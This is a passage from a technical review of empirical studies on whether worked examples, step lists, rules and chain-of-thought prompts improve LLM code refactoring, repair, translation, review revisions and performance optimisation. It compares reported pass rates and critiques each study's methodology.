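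Sampling several outputs still raised pass rates more than changing the prompt did. With five outputs, LLaMA 3's pass rate was 82.5%, about nine points above its zero-shot rate with one output. GPT-4o reached 93.7% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) also found that wording had a small effect. In its experiment on repeated rewriting, explicit requests for particular aspects of readability only slightly changed how the code developed.

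### Names, examples, steps and rules

Martin Fowler's *Refactoring*, a standard reference for programmers, catalogues 61 types of refactoring. Each entry has a name, a motivation, step-by-step instructions and, usually, code examples. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) turned this material into five prompts and tested them on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

The objective prompt gives only the purpose of refactoring, much like the zero-shot prompt in the StarCoder2 experiment. The name-only prompt, which Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues call zero-shot, names the type of refactoring to apply. The other three add two worked examples, Fowler's steps, and a formal rule, respectively. For Extract Variable, the steps are to check that the expression has no side effects, declare an immutable variable with its value, and replace the expression with the variable. The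 rules come from Ref-Finder, a tool that detects refactorings in a project's history. Its rule for Rename Method requires one method to have disappeared and another with a similar body to have appeared.

All five prompts instruct the model to return only the final code. The step-by-step prompt gives the model a procedure to follow but doesn't let it write out its reasoning, so it is not a chain-of-thought prompt.

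The researchers ran the prompts on the short before-and-after snippets in Fowler's catalogue and on 53 real refactorings from two Java projects, ANTLR4 and JUnit. For the catalogue, two of the researchers judged whether each output carried out the intended refactoring. For the real code, the team put the output back into the project, compiled it and ran the project's tests.

| Prompt | Catalogue success, GPT-4o-mini | Catalogue success, DeepSeek-V3 | Real code that compiled, GPT-4o-mini | Real code that compiled, DeepSeek-V3 |
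|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 29.5% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| Name only | 54.1% | 90.2% | 51.1% | 38.6% |
| Name and two examples | Not tested | Not tested | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Name and steps | 83.6% | 100% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Name and rule | 67.4% | 100% | 41.5% | 38.0% |

On the catalogue snippets, giving the steps instead of just the name raised GPT-4o-mini from 33 successful types to 51 out of 61, and DeepSeek-V3 from 55 to all 61. The rules cover only 46 of the types, so their percentages are not quite comparable. The objective prompt was bound to score badly here, because a good refactoring of another type counted as a failure. DeepSeek-V3 did better with just the name than GPT-4o-mini did with the steps, probably because it had already learned more of the catalogue, which left less for the steps to add.

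This test was favourable to the steps because the snippets average fewer than four lines and Fowler wrote the steps for exactly these refactorings. On real code, most of the advantage disappeared. GPT-4o-mini's output compiled less often with steps than with the name alone, and DeepSeek-V3's compiled only slightly more often. The two worked examples gave GPT-4o-mini its lowest compilation rate, 12 points below the name-only prompt, but raised DeepSeek-V3's by 2.4 points. With 53 refactorings, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these figures cannot rank the prompts. The examples were also at a disadvantage because Fowler's are in JavaScript and the code to be refactored was in Java.

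On real code, GPT-4o-mini's compiled refactorings caused an average of 0.81 new test failures with the name alone, and between 0.17 and 0.19 with examples, steps or rules. The standard deviation of the name-only figure is 5.4, so a couple of refactorings that broke dozens of tests could account for the whole difference. Almost all the failures came from one type of refactoring, replacing nested conditionals with guard clauses, which is the edit in the delivery-fee example. DeepSeek-V3 caused no new failures with any prompt that named the refactoring.

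Little of the real code compiled, and Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues traced most of the compiler errors to missing context. The model had seen the code to be refactored but not all of the code around it, so it used variables and methods that did not exist there, or declared ones that already did. Neither a list of steps nor an example from a book can supply those names. Including the surrounding class might have helped more than any of the five prompts.

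Another group of failures may not have come from the models. In every run, the output contained invalid tokens in roughly 48 of 179 attempts on ANTLR4, and both models failed in the same cases. In the published example, a string breaks off at a backslash followed by a line break, where one would expect the code for a new line. Two different models are unlikely to make that mistake in the same places run after run, so the script that processed their answers is a plausible cause. Such failures lower every prompt's score by a similar amount and make real differences between prompts harder to see.

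The measurements give limited support to the researchers' conclusion that rules work better than steps for GPT-4o-mini. Steps did better on catalogue success, compilation and new test failures. Rules produced shorter code (25.2 lines of real code against 27.4) that was slightly more similar to the developer's version (CodeBLEU of 0.597 against 0.589). The two-example prompt also scored 0.597, up from 0.558 with the name alone, so examples may have brought GPT-4o-mini's code a little closer to what the developers wrote. They had no such effect on DeepSeek-V3.

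### The total change and the gain from examples

Some of the most impressive results for few-shot refactoring measure improvement over the original code, but testing whether the examples help requires a comparison with zero-shot output. In *Refactoring Programs Using Large Language Models with Few-Shot Examples* (2023), Shirafuji, Oda and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simplify 880 correct Python programs from 44 introductory exercises. They generated ten outputs per program, and at least one was correct for 95.68% of the programs. Among the correct outputs, average cyclomatic complexity was 17.35% lower than in the originals, and average line count was 25.84% lower.

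Those percentages include everything GPT-3.5 would have done without examples. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, contained the instruction to make the program more readable, efficient and maintainable without changing its behaviour. If the zero-shot outputs had reduced complexity by 15%, say, the examples would account for little more than two percentage points. Cordeiro and colleagues and Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues both cite the totals in their surveys of earlier work without giving a zero-shot figure. The 95.68% also depends on having ten attempts and an automatic judge to reject the failures.

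The way Shirafuji and colleagues chose their examples is interesting in its own right. They wrote ten, each showing one simplification, such as replacing a `while` loop with a `for` loop or a nested `if` with a logical operator. They tried every example in a one-shot prompt on all 20 programs for each exercise, with ten outputs per program, and ranked the examples for that exercise by

```
score = 1000 × (correct outputs on this exercise) + (correct outputs on all exercises)
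```

The few-shot prompt used the three highest-scoring examples. An example can have at most 200 correct outputs on one exercise, and with the factor of 1,000, the overall total serves mainly to break ties.

This score rewards correctness and ignores simplicity. An example that led the model to return every program unchanged would get a perfect score, because the originals were all correct. The method therefore selects examples that rarely lead the model to break a program, which is sensible for a teaching tool, but those examples don't necessarily improve the code. The trials required 88,000 outputs and appear to have used the same 880 programs as the final evaluation. If so, the chosen examples would look somewhat better than they are, because they were selected for their scores on those programs.

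The filter could not catch every unwanted change. GPT-3.5 sometimes deleted comments or translated them into another language. These changes don't affect test results, but they matter a lot to whoever maintains the program.

*Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025) extends this line of work to C, C++, C#, Python and Java, and varies both the temperature (how random the sampling is) and the use of examples. Isolating the effect of examples requires comparing zero-shot and few-shot outputs in the same language and at the same temperature, because a high pass rate for one language could otherwise be due to easier programs or a model that has seen more of that language.

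Without a baseline, a success rate for few-shot prompting also can't tell us much about how much the examples help, though it does show how much room for improvement remains. Nunes, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) tested models on 127 maintainability problems from ten GitHub repositories. Lecture slides from LabSoft, Figueiredo's software engineering lab in Brazil, report that Llama with few-shot prompts fixed about 45% of methods. Almost 70% of participants saw an improvement in readability, but the slides also mention many compilation errors and failed tests, so more readable code isn't guaranteed to work.

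### The systematic review of 2026

Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about prompting in their review of 50 studies, *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*. They conclude that one-shot, few-shot, context-specific and chain-of-thought prompts are the most effective, depending on the programming language, and that these prompts reduce code smells by up to 89% in some cases. They also write that examples, prompt structure and project context can significantly improve refactorings.

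The conclusion covers almost every alternative to a bare instruction and does not rank them. The 89% is a best case, and it too measures change from the original code, so a programmer can't use it to estimate what adding an example would gain. Not all 50 studies bear on the question. In their introduction, Martinez and colleagues cite only five for the different ways to prompt a model, and even fewer may compare two prompts on the same code.

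The review also leaves out much of the evidence discussed here. Its search covered November 2022 to September 2025 and excluded preprints, which rules out the 2024 version of the StarCoder2 experiment. The multi-language study came too late, as did the work on Fowler's catalogue, which Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues published in a journal in 2026. The conference paper by Shirafuji and colleagues meets the criteria, but its main figures are totals. Martinez and colleagues found that researchers define accuracy in very different ways, and they call for a standard measure. Without one, a reviewer can't combine test results, smell counts and human judgements into an average effect for examples or for steps.

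## Do they help with bug fixing, translation and changed requirements?

Worked examples have helped models more reliably with adapting code to changed requirements than with bug fixing or translation. CodeEditorBench (Guo et al., 2024), the broadest comparison, tested 19 models on four kinds of edit with both a zero-shot and a three-shot prompt.

### The same two prompts on four kinds of edit

Guo and colleagues made the debugging tasks by inserting one to four basic errors, such as an unclosed bracket or a wrong condition, into working programs. The translation tasks cover C++, Java and Python. In the changed-requirements tasks, called "requirement switch" in the benchmark, the model has to turn a given solution to one programming problem into a solution to a related one.

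The problems come from public sources such as LeetCode, so models may have seen the solutions in training. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues filtered the 7,961 tasks by date into a subset called CodeEditorBench Plus. With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 passed 49.3% of the debugging tasks in the full set but only 31.6% in Plus. Guo and colleagues see such large gaps as a possible sign of leakage and base their analysis on Plus.

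The few-shot prompts for each kind of edit always contain the same three examples. Each model gave one answer per task, which had to pass every test. These are the Plus pass rates for five of the models, with the zero-shot figure first and the three-shot figure second:

| Model | Debugging | Translation | Changed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.6% → 34.5% | 46.5% → 51.7% | 26.4% → 30.3% |
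| GPT-3.5 | 29.0% → 27.0% | 47.5% → 36.4% | 17.7% → 20.1% |
| Gemini Ultra | 30.4% → 28.6% | 37.8% → 44.3% | 4.1% → 15.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 27.5% → 27.2% | 41.0% → 41.7% | 16.2% → 23.5% |
| OctoCoder | 4.2% → 5.0% | 39.2% → 29.0% | 3.0% → 5.4% |

GPT-4 gained on all three, while GPT-3.5 lost 11.1 points on translation. Across all 19 models, the changes were as follows:

| Kind of edit | Models that gained | Models that lost | No change | Median change |
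|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Translation | 9 | 10 | 0 | −0.3 points |
| Changed requirements | 19 | 0 | 0 | +3.6 points |
| Optimisation | 11 | 8 | 0 | +0.08 points |

The optimisation score is the average saving in time and memory, so its median is not comparable with the others.

The gain for all 19 models is striking, but the results aren't independent, because several of the models are variants of Code Llama or DeepSeek Coder and all used the same three examples. The date filter also complicates the comparison. Scores for changed requirements are identical in the full set and in Plus, so the filter apparently removed none of those tasks. If those tasks include older problems, a fairer comparison is with debugging in the full set, where 15 of the 19 models gained from examples and the median gain was 3.4 points. In translation, ten models gained and nine lost in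 the full set. GPT-3.5 lost 4.9 points there, less than half its loss on Plus.

The caption of CodeEditorBench's overview figure mentions a chain-of-thought setting, but the paper contains no chain-of-thought prompts or scores. Its evidence therefore covers only worked examples, tested on models from 2023 and early 2024.

### A new requirement in one test case

The prompt for changed requirements doesn't describe the new problem. It contains only the old code and one example each of the old and new behaviour, given as an input and its output. In one published case, the new input is the list 1, 4, 3, 7, 4, 5 with k = 3, and the output is 15. The sum of the elements up to position 3, counting from zero, is 15, but so is the largest product of length and smallest element over all stretches of the list that include that position. A model has to guess which function is intended, and 65% of the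 answers to these tasks ran but gave wrong results.

That case comes from a worked example in the three-shot prompt, and the example seems to be wrong. Its printed solution starts from the length of the list and can only return that number or a smaller one. It can never return 15 for a list of six numbers, so it must belong to another problem. If the experiment used the prompt as printed, all 19 models improved with at least one mismatched example in the prompt.

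The examples could not have supplied the missing requirement, since each task has a different one. They may have clarified that the answer should be a complete new function that solves a related problem. Gemini Ultra's scores fit this explanation. It nearly matched GPT-4 on debugging but passed only 4.1% of the changed-requirement tasks without examples, which looks more like the result of misreading the instruction than a lack of ability.

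### Revising code after a review

In code review, a colleague comments on a proposed change and the developer revises it. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models-based Code Review Automation*, Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Magicoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, write the revision. For each task, they used a keyword search of the training data to select three past revisions for the few-shot prompt. They scored the output by exact match with the developer's revision and by CodeBLEU.

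They also fine-tuned both models on about 6% of the training data and then used zero-shot prompts. These are the exact-match scores for GPT-3.5:

| Dataset | Reviewer's comment in the prompt | Zero-shot | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | Yes | 17.72% | 26.55% | 37.93% |
| Tufano | Yes | 13.52% | 19.79% | 22.16% |
| Tufano | No | 2.62% | 8.96% | 6.02% |
| Android | No | 0.49% | 2.34% | 2.34% |
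| Google | No | 0.16% | 2.89% | 6.71% |
| Ovirt | No | 0.48% | 1.64% | 3.05% |

In Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn's study, examples raised exact match on every dataset, but the largest gain, 659%, was a rise from only 0.22% to 1.67% on Ovirt. Fine-tuning usually worked better, although examples beat it on the Tufano data without comments and matched it on Android. The study did not combine the two methods. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (2025) combined them to repair security flaws, and fine-tuned GPT-4o with few-shot prompts had the highest exact match of the combinations tested, at 28.71%.

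The persona, an expert developer who always wants to improve the code, did not help much. The paper reports that it lowered GPT-3.5's exact match, but the results table shows a drop in only eight of the twelve comparisons and small increases in the other four. In one published case, the persona prompt led GPT-3.5 to make the developer's edit but also rename a variable and change a type. A longer instruction, which asked for high quality and adherence to coding conventions but added no detail about the particular edit, lowered exact match on all six datasets in zero-shot prompts.

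Examples raised Magicoder's score on CodeReviewer from 9.75% to 15.89% but lowered it from 8.65% to 2.93% on the Tufano data with comments. Its CodeBLEU score on the same Tufano data fell from 73.90% to 4.36%. Copying the input unchanged would score well on CodeBLEU, so the model must often have returned something other than revised code.

### How much of the gain is format?

Paul and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and scored the output before and after cleaning it up. GPT-3.5 often added an explanation, a title or a copy of the faulty code, any of which prevents an exact match. The researchers removed these additions with a set of rules and then by hand.

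| Dataset | Prompt | Exact match, raw output | Exact match, cleaned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review4Repair | Zero-shot | 6.90% | 22.06% |
| Review4Repair | Three examples | 9.54% | 21.18% |
| Tufano | Zero-shot | 17.86% | 31.70% |
| Tufano | Three examples | 27.69% | 28.21% |

In the raw output, the examples raised the score on the Tufano data by almost ten points. After cleaning, the zero-shot prompt scored higher on both datasets. The paper's text states that few-shot prompting remained better on Tufano, but its reported scores show the opposite. Even the cleaned zero-shot score given in the text, 30.13%, would be the higher of the two. Two developers who read a sample of the cleaned edits also judged that the zero-shot versions carried out the reviewer's request slightly more often.

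So the examples mainly taught GPT-3.5 to return bare code, which a short script can also achieve. This casts some doubt on the gains that Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn found, since they don't describe a comparable clean-up. But format may not explain all of those gains. On the Google data, examples raised CodeBLEU from 61.04% to 81.40%. Past revisions also show the model how little developers usually change, and a model that keeps more of the original will score higher.

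### One example for program repair

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, ran a more controlled comparison on 563 Java and 563 Python bugs from programming contests. Their two prompts differed only in whether they included a worked example, a faulty function for the greatest common divisor with its fix. The example was the same for every bug, apart from the programming language. Four open models from 2023 generated 30 patches per bug, and two of the researchers checked every patch that passed the tests. These are the numbers of bugs with a correct patch:

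| Model | Java, zero-shot | Java, one-shot | Python, zero-shot | Python, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28 | 50 | 15 | 46 |
| StarCoder | 53 | 75 | 54 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 118 | 127 | 93 | 121 |

All four models improved in both languages. The weaker models gained most in relative terms, but LLaMA 2's sevenfold increase on Java amounts to six more bugs fixed. DeepSeek-Coder fixed 28 more bugs on Python, a gain of about five percentage points. The models had 30 attempts per bug, so these results are closer to pass@30 than to the quality of a first answer.

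The greatest-common-divisor example contains no information about the bug to be fixed, and it came from the researchers, not the contest data. Leakage is therefore an unlikely cause. The zero-shot prompt contained only a general task description, the faulty function and a heading for the fixed one. An example may have helped these early models simply by showing that a corrected function should follow the heading.

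Sun and colleagues tried a third prompt that replaced the example with a bug analysis written by DeepSeek-Coder. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, it helped the two Llama models but cut DeepSeek-Coder's own Java total from 118 to 63. When the analysis named the wrong cause, the models tended to follow it.

Stronger models with more detailed prompts did not benefit in the same way. *FeedbackEval* (2025) is a Python repair benchmark whose prompts include a description of the function, surrounding context, repair guidelines and feedback such as failed test output. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of it with models from 2024.

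| Prompt | Repaired, original study | Repaired, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Few-shot | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 52.6% | 53.7% |

The few-shot prompt did slightly worse than the baseline in both studies. Chain-of-thought matched the baseline in the original study and beat it by 4.2 points in the replication. The baseline changed by 3.1 points between the two studies, so neither effect can be distinguished from noise. The replication's percentages all fit a sample of 95 tasks. If that was the sample size, the model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two in the replication) repaired one program fewer with the few-shot prompt than with the baseline, and four more with chain-of-thought.

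Lalonde and colleagues worked from the first version of *FeedbackEval*. A revised version concludes that chain-of-thought and a related reasoning technique brought the largest gains, and that examples selected for each task did better than ordinary few-shot prompts. In a separate test on 100 faulty Java programs, Lalonde and colleagues found that chain-of-thought raised the cost for GPT-4o-mini without a statistically supported gain.

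### More examples for translation

CodeEditorBench used at most three examples. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) tested 0, 5, 25, 125 and 625 randomly chosen examples on translations between six languages. It used three Gemini models from the 1.5 and 2.0 generations, with 6,000 translations per model at each setting. Its main measure, Pass@1, is the share of translations that compile, a much more lenient standard than passing all the tests.

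With 25 examples, this share rose from 53.8% to 61.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 57.4% to 61.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite improved by less than a percentage point. All three models peaked at 5 or 25 examples and then declined, in some cases almost to the zero-shot level. With 125 or more examples, a larger share of the failures were programs that compiled but crashed or gave wrong results. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 625-example prompt cost more than 21 times as much per translation as the 25-example one.

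A few examples can evidently help a model write valid code in the target language, which is easier than preserving the program's behaviour. *UniPar* (2025) did not find even this benefit in translation between systems for parallel computing. One or two examples barely changed the compilation rate, and three lowered it noticeably. Llama 3.3 70B made syntax errors even when the code it had to translate was similar or identical to the example in its prompt.

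### Do examples help more when the instruction is vague?

These results may be mixed because examples help most when the instruction leaves the task underspecified, as Khojah and colleagues concluded for new code. The CodeEditorBench results seem to fit this explanation, since source code and a target language define a translation far better than one test case defines a new requirement. The contrast between the sparse repair prompts of Sun and colleagues and the fuller ones in *FeedbackEval* fits too, although the models also differ. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), examples gave GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3 only limited gains in finding faulty code once the prompt contained a bug report.

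The Tufano data allow a more direct test of whether examples compensate for missing instructions, because Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn used them both with and without the reviewer's comment. Examples added almost the same amount in both conditions, 6.34 points without the comment and 6.27 with it. If they did compensate, they should have helped more without the comment, when GPT-3.5 has to guess what the reviewer wanted. The relative gain is much larger without the comment (242% against 46%), but only because the starting score is so low. Including the comment added almost 11 points, with or without examples.

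Examples can also make code generation worse. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that adding three fixed examples to the least detailed prompt cut GPT-OSS 20B's Java score from 39.57% to 14.35%. Retrieving examples for each task recovered most of the loss, but only with a more detailed prompt.

The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that examples can supply what all tasks of a kind have in common, such as the output format, the usual size of an edit, or the fact that the answer should be a new function. They are a poor substitute for stating a task's specific requirements in the instruction. Clearer instructions do help with those requirements. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), curating review comments for clarity raised the number of exactly matching revisions from 408 to 445, and a further version of the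 method raised it to 463.

### Repair with newer models

None of the comparisons of zero-shot and few-shot edits above used a model from 2026. Later repair experiments focus on other kinds of help. *BRIEF* (2026) gives existing repair systems an explicit statement of what the repair should achieve, checked against evidence. Adding this to one system, ReinFix, raised the number of correct repairs by about 61%, from 203 to 327 with GPT-6-Luna and from 192 to 309 with DeepSeek-V3.2, out of what appear to be 835 bugs. GPT-6-Luna's success rate of roughly 39% is about twice the 17% to 22% that the best 2023 model in the study by Sun and colleagues achieved on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. The 2023 model had an easier test, with 200 attempts at bugs confined to a single function whose location it was given. Bugs that require changes in several places remain difficult, and account for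 only 39 of GPT-6-Luna's 327 repairs.

Instructions about the repair process can also make a difference. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) concerns tests that stop working after the code they check has changed. A prompt that described an effective repair process improved the results of DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, in all four settings, which varied how much context the model received. Splitting the process into several prompts also helped GPT-5.4 in all four settings, but slightly lowered Qwen3-Coder's results.

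Smaller models can still do very badly on real projects. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, one attempt at each of 328 bugs from Python projects. It fixed 3.5% of them with reasoning off and 7.9% with it on.

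## Do they help a model make code faster?

Worked examples help most when a program selects them to suit the code being optimized. Fixed examples have helped some models and hurt others. Asking the model for a strategy first has produced more fast programs but also more broken ones. As with refactoring, a model can score well on correctness by returning the code unchanged.

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed comparison in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*. From an archive of C++ contest submissions, they paired earlier and later versions of one person's solution to a problem if the later version ran more than 10% faster. This produced 77,967 pairs for training and 978 for testing, with no problem appearing in both sets. For each test pair, the model received the slower program and had to speed it up. Its rewrite had to pass every test case for the problem,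 with a median of 104 cases per problem.

### Why the study used a simulated processor

Running times vary even for identical code because other work on the machine interferes. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were the same. The average measured speedup was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs reached 1.91×.

Random variation in timing can push the average speedup above 1 without any bias towards the second program. If one run takes twice as long as the other, the speedup is 2 or 0.5 depending on the order, and those two values average 1.25. Common scoring rules make this worse. The study counts any slowdown as a speedup of 1, which on real hardware would discard the unlucky timings and keep the lucky ones. Picking the fastest of eight attempts would then favour the luckiest timing.

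The researchers therefore ran every program in gem5, a simulator that models an Intel processor and reports the same time for the same program on every run. They compiled all programs with the compiler's optimisations switched on, so any speedup is beyond what the compiler achieved.

### Results on one attempt

The bare instruction was "Given the program below, improve its performance". The fixed-example prompt added two pairs of slow and fast programs, chosen at random and used for every test program. For the chain-of-thought prompt, the researchers included examples and asked the model for a potential strategy before the code. For the retrieval prompt, a program found the four slow programs in the training set most similar to the target and added them with their fast versions. A rewrite counts as optimised if it is correct and at least 10% faster.

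| Prompt, one attempt | GPT-4 optimised | GPT-4 correct | GPT-3.5 optimised | GPT-3.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 8.49% | 93.25% | 16.26% | 80.67% |
| Two fixed examples | 18.92% | 82.82% | 11.45% | 80.98% |
| Chain-of-thought with examples | 26.99% | 63.09% | 21.37% | 65.95% |
| Four retrieved examples | 51.02% | 79.35% | 28.02% | 79.65% |

Given only the instruction, GPT-4 optimised about half as many programs as the weaker GPT-3.5. Adding two fixed examples more than doubled the share of programs GPT-4 optimised but lowered GPT-3.5's share by almost five percentage points. Shypula and colleagues suggest that using the same examples every time may limit a model to the techniques in them. GPT-4 may have gained anyway because its edits had been so cautious without examples, and the examples made clear that a substantial rewrite was wanted.

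The 978 test programs solve only 41 problems, so GPT-3.5's loss is less certain than it would be with 978 unrelated tasks. GPT-4's gain of 42.5 points from retrieved examples is much too large to be due to chance. The number of examples doesn't explain the gain, since two retrieved examples gave GPT-4 almost the same result as four (50.00%).

Examples had a different effect on the smaller CodeLlama models. With one attempt, CodeLlama 13B wrote a correct program 10.02% of the time with only the instruction and 40.29% of the time with fixed examples, but the share of programs it optimised only rose from 0.41% to 2.25%. The researchers used versions of CodeLlama that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the examples probably helped mainly with format, as in some of the repair experiments.

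### Bolder edits break more programs

With the bare instruction, only 9% of GPT-4's correct answers were at least 10% faster than the original program, compared with 23% with fixed examples, 43% with chain-of-thought and 64% with retrieved examples. GPT-4 also broke more programs with each of the three longer prompts than with the bare instruction.

The number of programs broken for each one optimised varies a lot between prompting methods, though. Chain-of-thought prompting broke 37% of the programs and optimised 27%, while retrieved examples broke 21% and optimised 51%. A relevant example shows a change that worked on similar code, whereas a strategy the model comes up with itself may not suit the program. GPT-3.5 with fixed examples optimised fewer programs, with no real improvement in correctness.

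Broken programs matter less if the programmer can detect them. Shypula and colleagues also sampled eight rewrites per program and kept the fastest one that passed the tests:

| Prompt, best of eight attempts | GPT-4 optimised | GPT-4 correct | GPT-3.5 optimised | GPT-3.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 21.17% | 98.77% | 39.16% | 98.77% |
| Two fixed examples | 36.40% | 98.98% | 29.04% | 95.91% |
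| Chain-of-thought with examples | 42.74% | 84.87% | 43.05% | 91.72% |
| Four retrieved examples | 76.07% | 95.71% | 51.64% | 95.71% |

With retrieved examples, GPT-4 found a correct rewrite for 95.71% of the programs, which recovered most of the lost correctness. Chain-of-thought prompting recovered less, and GPT-4 still failed on 15% of the programs. It must have broken some of them on almost every attempt, as StarCoder2 did in refactoring.

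With GPT-4, eight attempts using the bare instruction optimised less than half as many programs as one attempt with retrieved examples. With GPT-3.5, the eight attempts optimised more programs than the one with examples (39.16% against 28.02%), as in the refactoring experiments.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of slow and fast programs, some of them synthetic. With one attempt per program, the model optimised 45.50% of programs and produced correct code for only 61.55%. With eight attempts, those figures rose to 87.63% and 95.09%. The average speedup over eight attempts was 6.86×, compared with 3.93× for GPT-4 with retrieved examples and 3.66× for the human programmers' later versions.

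These results depend on the quality of the tests. A programmer can keep the original when a rewrite fails, but a wrong rewrite that passes weak tests can do damage. The researchers read 120 of the fine-tuned model's optimised programs and found that 10 were faster because they used smaller arrays, which could fail on inputs larger than those in the tests. Another 26% of the changes were to input and output, such as replacing C++'s `cin` with the faster `scanf`. That helps in a contest, where reading the input can take up much of the running time, but many other programs would gain little from it.

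### Retrieval-augmented search

Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025), in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, used the same benchmark with newer models. Their method has four steps:

1. A model describes the program's algorithm in one sentence.
2. A search finds eight training pairs whose slow programs have similar descriptions.
3. The model rewrites the program eight times, each time with a different one of these pairs as its example.
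4. The fastest correct rewrite becomes the input for the next round.

After four rounds, the method has produced 32 programs. The other methods also got 32 attempts per program, so this comparison is fairer than most. The table gives the average speedup, with the share of programs optimised in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.31× (54%) | 1.73× (40%) | 2.89× (59%) |
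| Examples retrieved by code | 4.43× (82%) | 4.23× (77%) | 7.03× (93%) |
| The same, with search | 5.84× (86%) | 4.93× (77%) | 7.62× (95%) |
| Retrieval-augmented search | 8.03× (97%) | 8.70× (99%) | 9.18× (99%) |

So retrieved examples still had a large advantage over a bare instruction for models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the full method's gain came before it began searching. With DeepSeek V3.2, its first round of eight rewrites reached a speedup of 8.03×, which was higher than the speedup from 32 attempts with examples retrieved by code.

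Anupam and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the descriptions, which find programs with similar algorithms even when the code looks different. But some of the gain could come from more varied prompts, because the full method puts one example in each of eight prompts, while the other version puts four examples in a single prompt and samples it eight times. Sampling from eight one-example prompts, with the examples retrieved by code, would separate the two effects.

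They also tried two wordings of the bare instruction on GPT-4o. The wording that cast the model as an expert programmer gave a higher average speedup (2.31× against 2.16×), but with the plain wording the model optimised more programs (56.3% against 54.5%). Both differences are much smaller than the effect of relevant examples.

But retrieved examples did not always beat the instruction alone. Anupam and colleagues ranked the running time of Python programs from LeetCode against other solutions. With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, raised the average percentile from 58.7 to 77.6. With examples retrieved by code and search, it reached only 69.3, and with the full method it reached 87.9. Larger models beat that with the instruction alone and fewer attempts, including Qwen3-30B at 91.0, so using a stronger model helped more here than giving the weak one the best prompt.

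A variant of the method breaks each training pair into single changes and retrieves those instead, to make the edits easier for a programmer to follow. With GPT-4o, this cut the average edit size by 17% but reduced the speedup from 8.03× to 6.08×.

### Google's production code

The best evidence from outside contests comes from ECO, Google's system for optimising production code. Lin and colleagues tested four prompts on 48 past commits in which Google engineers had improved performance. The fourth prompt, ReAct, lets the model run commands, look at the output and continue. A fine-tuned Gemini Pro 1.0 made five attempts per commit with each prompt. Human experts scored all 960 edits, giving 1 for a correct edit that improved performance, 0.5 for a partial success and 0 for a failure.

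| Prompt | Average quality score | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.531 | 9.4 |
| ReAct | 0.510 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot | 0.404 | 12.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.344 | 22.6 |

The zero-shot prompt did best, and quality fell as the edits grew. The experiment favoured that prompt, partly because the fine-tuning data included examples in a similar format. The published zero-shot template also describes the optimisation to make, such as accumulating results to avoid extra work on maps, whereas the chain-of-thought template only asks the model to walk through how to optimise the code. If the test used these templates, the zero-shot prompt contained more useful information, much as the chain-of-thought prompt did in the StarCoder2 refactoring experiment.

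In a separate test on three small benchmarks, Lin and colleagues directly measured the speed of the code after each edit. On the benchmark with unnecessary copies, ReAct's best edit made the code 5.9 times as fast, compared with 3.59 times for a human expert's. But ReAct's median edit made the code only 1% faster, and its worst slowed it to a twentieth of its original speed. On the benchmark that needed memory reserved for a list, all the zero-shot edits made the code 20% to 22% faster, while the chain-of-thought edits ranged from less than a tenth of the original speed to 22% faster.

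Prompts that encourage bold edits are much less useful when the results can't be measured. Best-of-eight sampling would find that 5.9× edit, but Google can't usually deploy several versions of the same production code to see which is fastest. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the edit most similar to the original code. This rule avoids most of the very bad edits, but following it in the copying benchmark would have meant choosing a ReAct edit with a 1% gain.

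The pattern was similar in deployment. Google accepted about 57% of ECO's edits that reserved memory and 47% of those that removed copies, but only 15% of those that restructured the use of maps. Map edits involve more code and subtler behaviour. Tests, the model's own review and human reviewers filtered out most mistakes, and Google rolled back fewer than 0.5% of the more than 6,400 commits that reached production. Its engineers use all four prompts and found no clear rule for when each works best.

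### Results from 2026

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts*, tried the example and chain-of-thought prompts from the 2023 study on Python code, with GPT-4o:

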